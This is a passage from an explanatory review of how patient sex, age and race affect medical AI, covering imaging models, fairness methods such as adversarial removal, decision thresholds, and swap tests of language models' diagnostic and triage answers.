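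No single measurement is an obvious substitute for sex in stroke scores, because nobody has established why women had a higher risk or why the difference faded. Teppo and colleagues note that more detailed scores predict strokes slightly better but are too complex for everyday use. If the difference returned, or persisted in countries with poorer care, a score that added points for sex only in combination with other risk factors would represent it better than the old point did.

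## Age and race in medical images

Medical images can reveal a patient's race, sex and approximate age, and a developer can't remove that information by deleting a field, as they could delete the point for sex from a stroke score. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally believe to be almost impossible. In tests that included images from other hospitals, the networks had an AUC of 91% to 99% for X-rays, 87% to 96% for chest CT scans and 81% for mammograms. Researchers had already shown that networks can infer sex and approximate age from chest X-rays.

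Nobody has fully explained how the networks detect race. Gichoya and colleagues tried to predict race from other information about the same patients. Body mass index gave an AUC of 55%, the diagnoses at most 61%, and breast density combined with age 61%. A model that combined age, sex, diagnoses and body size reached only 65%. The networks could still detect race when the researchers removed the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, or used a filter that left no visible anatomy. They usually did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with all of it. Cropping or blurring an image is therefore unlikely to hide the patient's race.

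These tests rule out several simple explanations, but as the researchers acknowledge, many slight differences could still add up to a strong signal. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a different result for heart ultrasound videos. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate, did not carry over well to other institutions, and seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

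### Encoding an attribute and using it

Researchers test whether a disease model encodes an attribute by freezing the layers that produce its representation of the image and training a simple model to predict the attribute from that representation. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, did this for networks that detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The average error in predicting age was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years when guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age. The effusion networks had therefore encoded some information about age, although nobody had trained them to.

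Being able to estimate a patient's age from a diagnostic network's representation of an image doesn't show that age affected the diagnosis. The last layer of the network typically computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. If it gives no weight to the numbers that track age, the diagnosis doesn't depend on them, even though they can still be used to estimate age. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) says it is unclear how to establish that a model uses the information it encodes.

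### Age in brain scans for Alzheimer's disease

Using an attribute in a model can also be appropriate. Suppose that 5% of the 70-year-olds and 30% of the 85-year-olds at a clinic have Alzheimer's disease, and that a pattern on a brain scan is six times as common in people with the disease as in those without it. By Bayes' rule, a 70-year-old with this pattern has a 24% risk and an 85-year-old has a 72% risk. If the clinic sees equal numbers of each age, a model with no information about age would give both a risk of 56%. These base rates are invented, but the real link between age and Alzheimer's disease meets the rough test for a fair pathway.

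Healthy brains shrink with age, so moderate shrinkage is stronger evidence of disease at 70 than at 85. If the pattern were only twice as common in 85-year-olds with the disease as in healthy ones, the older patient's risk would be 46% rather than 72%. A good model therefore has to raise its estimate for older patients because the disease is more common at their age, and lower it because shrinkage is weaker evidence.

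Equal numbers in the training data do not guarantee equal accuracy across groups. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2026) cites a network for detecting Alzheimer's disease that performed markedly better in women than in men, although its training data were balanced by sex.

Other correlations in image archives disappear when a different hospital uses the model. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models for COVID-19 and pneumonia that had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. This helps prediction if one hospital in the archive treated sicker patients, but not at a hospital outside the archive. *ShortKit-ML* cites research in which the scanner model strongly predicted whether an image was labelled as showing a hip fracture. The direction of the X-rays through the chest can also be misleading, because when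 patients are too ill to stand, technicians often use a portable machine to image them from the front.

An attribute's link to disease in a dataset can be partly real and partly an artefact of how the data were collected. Suppose an archive's Alzheimer's scans come from a memory clinic, where the average age is 80, and its healthy scans come from university volunteers with an average age of 60. Age is a risk factor for Alzheimer's, but this archive exaggerates its effect. A model trained on it would underestimate the risk of a 60-year-old patient with memory problems. Removing age would replace that error with another, because the model would then ignore a real risk factor. Bringing the ages in each group closer to those of future patients with and without the disease would reduce the exaggeration and keep the real effect.

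### How adversarial removal works

Adversarial removal tries to produce a representation from which nobody can recover the attribute. The network has an encoder, which turns the image into a representation, and two sets of final layers, called heads. One head predicts the disease and the other, the adversary, predicts the attribute. For age, training repeats these steps:

1. The encoder turns a batch of images into representations.
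2. Each head makes its predictions, and the program measures their errors.
3. The program adjusts each head to reduce its own error, so the adversary gets better at predicting age.
4. The program adjusts the encoder to reduce the disease head's error and increase the adversary's error.

The encoder thus minimises

error in predicting disease − λ × error in predicting age,

where λ sets the strength of removal. If λ is too small, the representation still reveals age. If it is too large, the encoder may discard information about the disease. When training ends, developers can discard the adversary. They should then train a new model to predict age from the representation, because the original adversary may have failed only because it was weak.

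Removing all information about age or race imposes demographic parity on the predictions, while removing it within each diagnosis aims at equalized odds. Petersen and colleagues make this point for sex.

### When removal cannot help

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with *No Fair Lunch*, proves a limit on all methods that remove information about attributes such as age or race from a model's representations. If the training and test data come from the same distribution, these methods cannot delete information that ordinary training would have encoded without harming performance.

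The proof divides an image into disease features D, which the disease causes, and group features G, which the attribute causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, D might be the lesion and G the colour of the surrounding skin. Let A be the patient's group, Y the diagnosis and R the representation. The mutual information I(Y; R) measures how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about Y, and is zero if the two are independent.

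Jones and colleagues assume that ordinary training encodes the features needed to predict the diagnosis and ignores the rest. This describes an ideal model with unlimited data. They call removal effective if the ordinary representation contains information about A and the new one contains none. They call it harmless if the new representation contains as much information about the diagnosis as the whole image does, so that

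I(Y; R) = I(Y; D, G).

If removal is effective, the ordinary model must have encoded group features. By assumption, it does so only if they help predict the diagnosis, so in the training data G must add information about Y that D does not contain.

Now suppose that removal is also harmless. Jones and colleagues argue that a representation that reveals nothing about the group can depend only on D, so I(Y; R) is at most I(Y; D). By the chain rule for mutual information,

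I(Y; D, G) = I(Y; D) + I(Y; G | D).

The last term is the extra information that G provides once D is known. Since I(Y; R) equals the left side and cannot exceed the first term on the right, the last term must be zero in the test data. But G did provide extra information in the training data, so the training and test distributions must differ.

One step in this argument is not always valid. Suppose a disease is equally common in women and men and makes part of an X-ray brighter, but women's images are brighter even without it. Brightness adjusted for sex can contain everything the image shows about the disease and have the same distribution in both sexes, so that it reveals nothing about the patient's sex. But computing it requires group features as well as disease features.

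The conclusion still holds under the slightly stronger assumption that ordinary training keeps only the best estimate of each patient's risk. If removing group information is harmless, that estimate can be calculated from a representation that contains no information about the group, so the estimate contains none either. Because the ordinary model kept only this estimate, it had no group information to remove.

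Real networks keep unnecessary information, such as age in a model that doesn't use it. Removing such information doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy or bring any benefit. Jones and colleagues add that removal could help a model with too little training data by reducing the number of patterns it can fit. Their theorem doesn't give the size of the accuracy loss. Zhao and Gordon's bound does, but only for differences in base rates, whereas the theorem also covers differences in presentation and annotation.

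For Alzheimer's disease, the theorem implies that removing age from a well-trained model will make it less accurate for patients like those in the training data. Removing age can improve the model only if the link between age and the disease is different where doctors use the model than in the training data.

### Experiments with artificial bias

Jones and colleagues tested adversarial removal with 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina. They divided patients in five datasets into two groups by age, sex, race or skin type, depending on the dataset, which gave 11 combinations of dataset and characteristic. When the training and test images came from the same unaltered dataset, adversarial removal left accuracy about the same or reduced it for both groups in all 11 combinations.

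They then damaged the training data for one group in each combination and tested the models on undamaged images.

| Type of disparity | Damage to half of the group's images showing disease | Effect of removal on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Made less sharp | Better for the damaged group if its members were easy to recognise |
| Prevalence | Deleted | Little benefit |
| Annotation | Labelled as healthy | Little benefit |

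The prevalence result probably arises because deleting half of one group's disease images makes the disease rarer in that group's training data. The encoder can then match the two groups' representations only by distorting information about the disease, as in the breast cancer example. Rebalancing the data would correct the base rate without this distortion.

Across the three kinds of damage, the results also depended on how well a network could recognise the group from the image. Removal tended to improve accuracy in the damaged group without harming the other when recognition was easy, but it substantially reduced accuracy in both when recognition was difficult. Jones and colleagues suggest that when recognition is difficult, the image features that reveal the group are entangled with those that reveal the disease.

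These experiments show that removal can work when the distribution changes, but not how often it would work in hospitals. Real differences in presentation are more complicated than a loss of sharpness, and the unaltered datasets, which the researchers treated as unbiased, probably have biases of their own. A hospital would also need unbiased test data to check that removal had worked, and if it had enough of those data, it could train on them instead.

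### Testing for a shortcut

Brown and colleagues developed a test of whether a model's use of an attribute affects its fairness. They added a second head that predicts age and varied its influence on the encoder. Positive settings train the encoder to represent age more strongly, and negative settings train it to suppress age information, as in adversarial removal. For effusion, they trained 125 networks, five at each of 25 settings. They then measured how strongly each network encoded age and how much its sensitivity and false positive rate changed with the patient's age. They conclude that the model has learned a shortcut if these two rates vary more with age in networks that encode age more strongly.

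The test used a public archive of chest X-rays and two altered versions of it. One version widened the age gap between patients with and without effusion to 11 years, and the other almost eliminated it. A correlation of 0 in the table means that how strongly the model encoded age had no consistent effect on fairness, and 1 would mean that stronger encoding always made the model less fair.

| Training data | Correlation between age encoding and unfairness | Average AUC |
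|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 88.2% |
| Larger age gap | 0.67 | 90.1% |
| Ages balanced | −0.12 (not significant) | 88.3% |

The results also confirm that how well a network encodes age is a poor measure of how much it uses age. Among networks that could predict age to within about nine years, error rates changed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data, and by 47% per decade after training on the data with the larger gap.

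In another dataset, the researchers found that models for detecting an enlarged heart used race as a shortcut. Some models that encoded race less strongly were fairer than the ordinary models and just as accurate, so using race does not seem to have improved accuracy in this example.

The result for acne was less clear. Patients with acne were almost 19 years younger on average than patients with other skin conditions, and the model was much less sensitive in older patients. Changing how strongly the model encoded age had no significant effect on this difference in sensitivity, so Brown and colleagues looked for other explanations, such as acne looking different in older skin. But the correlation between age encoding and the difference was 0.18, close to the statistically significant 0.22 that they counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion.

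The test also cannot distinguish a shortcut from a real risk factor without further judgement. The effusion models became both more accurate and less fair when the age gap was larger. The researchers seem to have altered the test images in the same way as the training images, so age did predict effusion among the patients tested. When age predicts disease, even an accurate model is likely to have different error rates at different ages, as it did for race in the diabetes example. A good Alzheimer's model would probably fail the test for the same reason.

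Brown and colleagues deal with this by redefining a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that changes fairness without considerably improving performance. The user has to decide what counts as considerable. The test measures how much accuracy a model gains from age in the available data, but whether that gain will last depends on the patients the model is used for.

### Fairness at a new hospital

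Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied how corrected models perform at new hospitals. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training and several methods for improving fairness, including adversarial removal. They mainly compared groups by the share of sick patients the model missed.

In Boston, an ordinary model for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap in error rates of about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some corrected models nearly closed this gap with a similar AUC. But among models that predicted whether an X-ray was free of disease, those with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in calibration, as Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem would suggest. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for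 sex and −0.64 for race.

The researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from five other archives in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a high AUC in Boston generally had a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For effusion and age, the correlation between a network's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lungs and combinations of sex and race, it was −0.50, so the networks that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of disease and attribute.

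A model trained in California to recognise healthy X-rays wrongly cleared sick women and sick men there at almost the same rate. In Boston, its error rate was higher than in California by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men. A fairness test in California could not have revealed this difference.

Yang and colleagues also asked which models a developer should choose without data from the new hospital. Choosing the models that encoded the least information about the attribute led to smaller gaps at other hospitals than choosing those with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Adversarial removal gave the smallest average gap of the methods they compared. Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes its advantage over methods that focus on the worst-served group as slight. The published p-values for these comparisons are below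 10⁻¹¹, but they seem to come from resampling the same 42 test settings 1,000 times, which would greatly overstate the certainty.

The success of removal here does not contradict the theorem, which concerns performance on the same distribution, but Yang and colleagues measured gaps in error rates on a different one. A smaller gap can also mean that the best-served group is doing worse, as in the colorectal cancer study.

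In *Positive-Sum Fairness* (2024), Belhadj, Park and colleagues at the medical AI company Lunit tested the effects of removing or adding information about race in chest X-ray models. For lung lesions, using adversarial training to remove this information narrowed the gap in AUC between racial groups but lowered the AUC of at least one group. Giving the network the patient's race as an extra input widened the gap but raised the AUC in every group. The estimates for individual groups are imprecise because the test set had only 3,403 images and the researchers included groups with as few as five positive cases.

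### Age and sex in skin lesion images

Raumanns and colleagues studied how the mix of patients in the training data affects adversarial removal. They built ten training sets from a large archive of magnified skin photographs, seven with different proportions of women and men and three with different age distributions. They compared ordinary training with adversarial removal and a "reinforcing" method that rewards the network for predicting the patient's sex or age. The test sets had equal numbers of each sex or age group, and equal numbers of benign and malignant lesions.

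When all or nearly all the training images came from men, the ordinary model ranked men's lesions clearly better than women's, and adversarial removal did little to narrow the gap. It narrowed the gap mainly when most of the training images came from women, but in most of those training sets the ordinary model already performed about equally well for both sexes.

The paper's accounts of this result differ. Its abstract reports that both methods narrowed or eliminated gaps in balanced and mostly female datasets, while one passage in the discussion limits the success to adversarial training on women alone. Any improvement from training on women alone cannot come from removing information about sex, because an adversary that sees only women cannot learn to distinguish them from men.

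None of the methods solved the problem for age. The AUC was highest in patients aged 50 or younger and generally fell with age, even when older patients made up most of the training set. Raumanns and colleagues think wrinkles and changes in pigment hide signs of cancer in older skin. If so, removing information about age would not make the cancer easier to see, and might prevent the network from adjusting for the surrounding skin.

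The evidence is weak because each result comes from five runs and the researchers did no significance tests. They also used different software for the adversarial models, with settings chosen for the ordinary model, so some of the differences may not be due to removal. Because women and men had the same share of malignant lesions in these datasets, the experiment could not measure what a model loses when sex is a risk factor.

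### Ranking and threshold differences in chest X-rays

Yang and colleagues and Brown and colleagues measured differences in error rates at a threshold shared by all groups. Such a gap can arise because the model ranks one group's images less well, or because it ranks both groups' images equally well but gives one group higher scores overall. Correcting poor ranking may require retraining, whereas a new threshold can change the error rates that result from one group's higher scores.

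In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) examined 117 chest X-ray models, one for each pairing of nine publicly available image encoders with 13 findings, such as effusion or a collapsed lung. They set each model's threshold to detect 80% of positive cases in a validation set. Two hospitals, in Boston and at Stanford, had recorded patients' race. The table compares the racial groups with the highest and lowest values at each hospital.

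| | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant difference in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median difference in AUC | 6.0 points | 3.4 points |
| Difference in AUC expected by chance | 4.6 points | 3.3 points |
| Models with a significant difference in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false positive rate | 11.8 points | 5.9 points |
| Difference in false positive rate expected by chance | 3.8 points | 2.9 points |

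Large differences are expected by chance because the highest of several imprecise figures always exceeds the lowest, and because several X-rays of one patient provide less information than the same number from different patients. When the researchers assigned race to patients at random and treated every image as independent, 52% of the tests of false positive rates were significant, instead of the expected 5%.

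Combining data from different hospitals can be misleading too. Across all patients, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUC, although none did within either hospital. All the Hispanic patients in the test data came from Boston and most of the Asian patients came from Stanford, so comparing races partly meant comparing hospitals.

The lack of significant differences in AUC does not prove that the models rank all groups equally well. In Boston, a difference typically had to exceed about 8 points to be significant, even before correction for multiple tests, so the study could have missed one large enough to matter. Racial differences in sensitivity were not significant at either hospital, perhaps because relatively few images show a finding.

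Even so, the error rates are consistent with a shift in scores between racial groups. In Boston, the racial group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, about twice as many as expected by chance. Among patients under 40, the median model detected 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients, with false positive rates of 13% and 28%. If the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, these rates imply an AUC of about 79% in Hispanic patients and 78% in White patients. The models would then separate sick from healthy patients about equally well in both groups, but in effect apply a stricter threshold to Hispanic patients.

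Within hospitals, AUC differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 models, and false positive rate did in 116. Changing thresholds could not fully correct the models with AUC differences, because they ranked patients less accurately in some age groups than in others. Differences between patients with different types of insurance largely disappeared when the researchers compared patients of similar age.

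### What separate thresholds could fix

If a model ranks patients equally well in two groups, a hospital can satisfy equalized odds without retraining it by choosing a threshold for each group that gives both groups the same sensitivity and false positive rate. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining thresholds before retraining a model, but they did not test any method of changing them.

The reported figures for patients under 40 allow an estimate of the effect of equalizing error rates. If 50 of 1,000 Hispanic patients have a finding, lowering their threshold to match the error rates of White patients would detect 35 of these cases instead of 25, but would increase false alarms from about 124 to 266, or about 14 extra false alarms for each extra case detected. This could be worthwhile for a collapsed lung, which may need urgent treatment, but not for an old fracture. Raising the threshold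 for White patients instead would reduce false alarms among them but miss more cases.

The fairness of the change depends on whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in both groups. If it does, separate thresholds would treat patients with equal risks differently, as in the diabetes example. But if the model underestimates risk in Hispanic patients, a lower threshold for them corrects an error. The hospital could achieve the same result by recalibrating the scores for each group and keeping one threshold.

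Either approach requires the hospital to know each patient's race and use it openly, which may be harder to defend than using a model that relies on race implicitly. In the United States, such a tool would fall under Section 1557. The right thresholds may differ between hospitals, since the racial gap in false positive rates was twice as large in Boston as at Stanford.

### Why the cause remains unknown

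One would expect a shift in scores if the models used race as a risk factor. When a finding is less common in one group, a network that can recognise the group may lower the scores of everyone in it by a similar amount. This would leave their ranking almost unchanged, as the race term does in the advanced breast cancer model. But the same shift could arise even if the models did not use race, for example if patients in one group were less ill when X-rayed, or had fewer other conditions that resemble the finding.

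Lotfinia and colleagues ruled out some explanations. When they compared patients of similar age at the same hospital, with X-rays taken from the same direction, 88 of the 117 models still had a significant racial difference in false positive rate. Encoders trained on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group had a median gap of 9.6 percentage points, similar to the 9.2 points for the public encoders. An untrained encoder with random settings had a gap of 9.3 points. The encoders' training therefore does not seem to be the source of the gap. However, the researchers trained the final layer of every model on the same kind of hospital data, so that layer could have learned a link between race and disease.

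Mistaken labels are another possibility. If radiologists' reports omitted a finding more often for one group, some correct positive predictions for that group would be counted as false alarms, and a model trained on those labels would also learn to give the group lower scores. As with undiagnosed diabetes, a more accurate test of the same patients, such as a CT scan, would be needed to show whether the lower scores reflect less disease or missing diagnoses.

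## Patient demographics in language model diagnosis

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can suggest a diagnosis or treatment from a written description of a patient. Unlike an X-ray, a written case often gives the patient's age, sex or race in a few words, so a researcher can change only those words and see whether the model's answer changes. For example, *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds one phrase at a time to emergency cases, such as a note that the patient needs an interpreter, and keeps the symptoms and vital signs the same.

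These swap tests show whether an attribute affects the answer. Many studies count any effect as bias, but some changes are correct.

### When the answer should change

Suppose a doctor describes a 60-year-old with a new breast lump to a language model, first as a woman and then as a man. Among people urgently referred to English breast clinics, women were at least six times as likely as men of the same age to have cancer. If the model estimates a 12% risk for the woman, it should estimate about 2% or less for the man. A model that gave both the same risk would pass the swap test but be wrong about at least one of them. It would also be wrong to divide the woman's risk by a hundred, the ratio of women's risk to men's in the general population.

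If a researcher changes only the race of a patient with a broken thigh bone, the model's choice of painkiller should stay the same. Race is no reason to give a different painkiller for the same fracture and signs of pain.

A valid test therefore needs a reference risk for each group among people with the same symptoms. The size of the model's error is then

(model's risk for women / model's risk for men) ÷ (real risk for women / real risk for men).

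The result is 1 if the model gets the difference right. If the real ratio is six, a model that ignores sex scores 1/6, and one that applies the hundredfold ratio scores about 17.

The reference used to judge a model can itself be distorted. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites evidence that women with acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, wait longer for assessment and get less thorough tests than men. A model that perfectly matched records of this care would repeat these disparities. Someone also has to judge whether the link between demographics and disease would remain in an unbiased setting, as in Jones and colleagues' test for fair pathways.

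### Differences due to chance

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A swap test needs to measure how often the answer changes when the identical case is submitted again.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models pain treatment cases that either described the patient as a man or woman of one of four races or implied this through a name. Changing the patient's identity changed the answer only slightly more often than repeating the identical question did. The difference between the two rates was typically half a percentage point.

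None of the study's 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On 50 cases written by a clinician, nearly all the differences in pain ratings were no more than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because the data could not rule out differences of up to 16 percentage points in how often some models offered one. The few differences that were significant within a single model favoured Black patients. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's demographics, as different models recommended the higher opioid dose for a White man in 6% to 93% of their answers.

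Such a test can easily mislead. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of answers, so the pilot could not have revealed bias. In the main study, one model rated pain slightly lower for "Greg Baker" than for any of the other 15 names. It showed no such difference for "Todd Walsh", the other White man. If the study had used only one name per group, and "Greg Baker" had been the name for White men, the result would have looked like a bias against them.

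For *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis, and asked four models for the five most likely diagnoses. The lists for women and men differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of cases, although on average they shared about four of the five. The researchers did not check how much two lists for the same sex would differ. Chance probably explains some of the differences, because the lists differed more when the models' answers were set to be more random.

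### Exaggerated base rates

A model can also exaggerate a real difference between groups. Zack and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, did this when it wrote patient cases. According to Young and Matthews' summary of the study, the cases were stereotyped and did not reflect the real demographic diversity of patients with each condition. A systematic review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, adds that GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups.

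*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) examined OLMo-7B, a small open model. In the cases of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, that the model wrote, 69% of the patients were Black, compared with about 38% of American adults with the disease. If the model used its own proportions for diagnosis, Bayes' rule implies that it would overstate the risk for Black people relative to everyone else by a factor of 3.7.

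Of the hepatitis B patients the model generated, 74% were Asian. The paper compares this with 21.1%, but that figure seems to be the share of Asian adults who have ever been infected. A valid comparison would use the share of hepatitis B patients who are Asian.

Forcing a model to guess can also make exaggeration look worse than it is. When Tsintsiper and colleagues left out the patient's sex and required a guess, all four models labelled every psychiatry case female and every cardiology case male. If 60% of psychiatric patients with those symptoms were women, "female" would be the best guess every time, so a rate of 100% does not show what proportion the model would estimate. When allowed to decline, one model always did, and the others did in 58% to 84% of cases.

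*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) compares model answers more directly with real rates. Keough gave four models short descriptions of people of different races, gender identities and incomes, and asked them to fill in a depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 24, as such a person would be statistically likely to. The table compares the differences between groups' average scores with the same differences in an American national health survey. It leaves out the transgender profiles, for which the survey has no data.

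| Comparison | Real difference | Difference in the models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | +0.33 | −0.13 |
| Hispanic minus White | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| Asian minus White | −0.76 | −1.07 |
| Women minus men | +0.94 | +0.84 |
| Low minus high income | +2.02 | +4.75 |

The models roughly reproduced the difference between women and men, did not reproduce two of the racial differences, and more than doubled the income gap. Part of the increase in the income gap arose because the descriptions said that the low-income people were on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Survey participants with low incomes and Medicaid have higher scores than low-income participants overall. Using their scores would make the real gap about 3.3 points, still well below the models' 4.75.

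The models also differed in ways the averages don't show. Two gave Black people higher depression scores than White people, as in the survey, and two gave them lower scores. All four overstated depression in every group, and 18% of the simulated people reached the usual threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of real adults. An instruction to pay more or less attention to demographics could not correct all these errors. However, the models were simulating people rather than diagnosing them, so the results don't show how the models would assess a patient's symptoms.

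### Triage, tests and treatment

The largest swap test in emergency medicine found small changes in most decisions and large ones in mental health referrals. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 500 emergency cases. Each case had one unlabelled version and 23 versions labelled with the patient's race, gender identity, sexual orientation, income or housing. The models answered four questions about each version, for a total of 432,000 answers. The table shows the average difference between labelled and unlabelled versions, as a percentage of the scale.

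| Decision | Least affected model | Most affected model |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Further tests | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Treatment or admission | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Mental health assessment | 2.2% | 25.0% |

This measure ignores the direction of each difference, so chance alone would make it positive. This makes the figures in the first three rows hard to interpret. A separate analysis of all the models combined found that they rated Black, homeless and transgender patients, among others, as urgent 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more often than unlabelled patients.

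Chance cannot explain the results for mental health. In one case, a 45-year-old has lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment when the patient was labeled gay, bisexual or transgender, but not when the case had no label. Two doctors who reviewed such cases found no clinical reason for an assessment. The models also recommended one when the label was "heterosexual", so in this case mentioning sexual orientation may have mattered more than which orientation it was.

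Omar and colleagues acknowledge that depression is more common among LGBTQ and homeless people but did not use its real frequency as a reference. A higher base rate could justify some extra assessments, but not the change for heterosexual patients, who make up most of the population and so have close to the average risk.

The published version of the study, from April 2025, is larger, with 1,000 cases, 32 patient backgrounds for each case and more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and advised no further tests more often for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that some LGBTQ groups received recommendations for mental health assessments six to seven times as often as other groups. The income result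 is easier to judge because poorer people tend, if anything, to be less healthy, so a higher risk of disease is unlikely to explain the extra scans for richer patients. The models may have learned this pattern from records that reflected who could pay.

*EQUITRIAGE* tested five models on 9,346 pairs of cases based on emergency visits in Boston. Swapping the patient's gender and first name changed the urgency score in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. The direction of the change also varied by model. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man, while for two other models the split was nearly even.

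Yet DeepSeek's scores were almost equally well calibrated for women and men when Young and Matthews compared them with actual hospital admissions. The two results could both hold if the changes affect too few patients to alter the averages much, or if women with the same recorded symptoms really need admission less often. Doctors' admission decisions could also be biased against women, which calibration would not reveal.

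The researchers also removed the patient's name, age and gender. For Google's Gemini-3-Flash, the share of pairs with different scores fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as when they repeated an identical question. This is expected, because removing those details makes the two versions of each case nearly identical. But agreement with the hospital's own triage scores fell by only 2.3%, so most of what the model needed to reproduce those scores was in the symptoms, vital signs and other details. That may not hold for diagnosis, where age and sex can change the probability of a disease several times over. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered agreement with the hospital's scores in all five and made four more sensitive to gender.

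### Difference awareness

A model that ignored sex and race would pass every swap test that counts any change in the answer as bias. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) found that such a model could score perfectly on 32 of the 37 fairness tests for language models they reviewed. They developed eight sets of questions to test whether models distinguish between groups when they should and not otherwise.

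Each set has 1,000 questions for which the right answer distinguishes between two groups and 1,000 for which it treats them alike. For example, a synagogue hiring a director may prefer Jewish candidates, but most employers may not consider religion. Four sets test facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. The other four depend on stated values, such as whether a stereotype makes an insult more harmful. Wang and colleagues calculate two scores:

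difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that require a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where the groups should be treated alike).

Suppose a model correctly distinguishes the groups in 600 of the first 1,000 questions and wrongly distinguishes them in 200 of the second 1,000. Its difference awareness is 60% (600 of 1,000) and its contextual awareness is 75% (600 of 800). These scores resemble sensitivity and positive predictive value, respectively. A model that always treats groups alike has a difference awareness of zero.

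The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b did best on older fairness tests, with close to perfect scores, but rarely scored above 75% on either new measure. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness.

Wang and colleagues added four prompts meant to reduce bias, one of which told the model that the law forbids considering any protected characteristic. The prompts lowered difference awareness scores on nearly every set of questions, most of all on those that depend on values. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to recognise differences led them to also distinguish between groups that they should have treated alike.

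*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models may be able to recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. In its two-stage method, the model first identifies which differences matter in the situation and then makes a decision. This improved results for ten models on four benchmarks. A doctor could similarly ask a model how the risk of cancer differs between women and men with a breast lump before asking about the patient.

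Nobody seems to have tested how much a prompt against bias would harm medical diagnosis. Wang and colleagues say that their questions leave out medical reasons for treating groups differently. A prompt that made a model ignore sex would produce the same errors as deleting sex from a risk calculator, but a model might follow the instruction only partly.

Evidence on the newest models is also missing. The pain study collected its answers in November 2026 and included an open model released the month before, but its models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were small or older, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Keough also chose low-cost models. None of these studies checks whether a leading model's diagnoses change with sex or race in line with the real risks of patients with the same symptoms.
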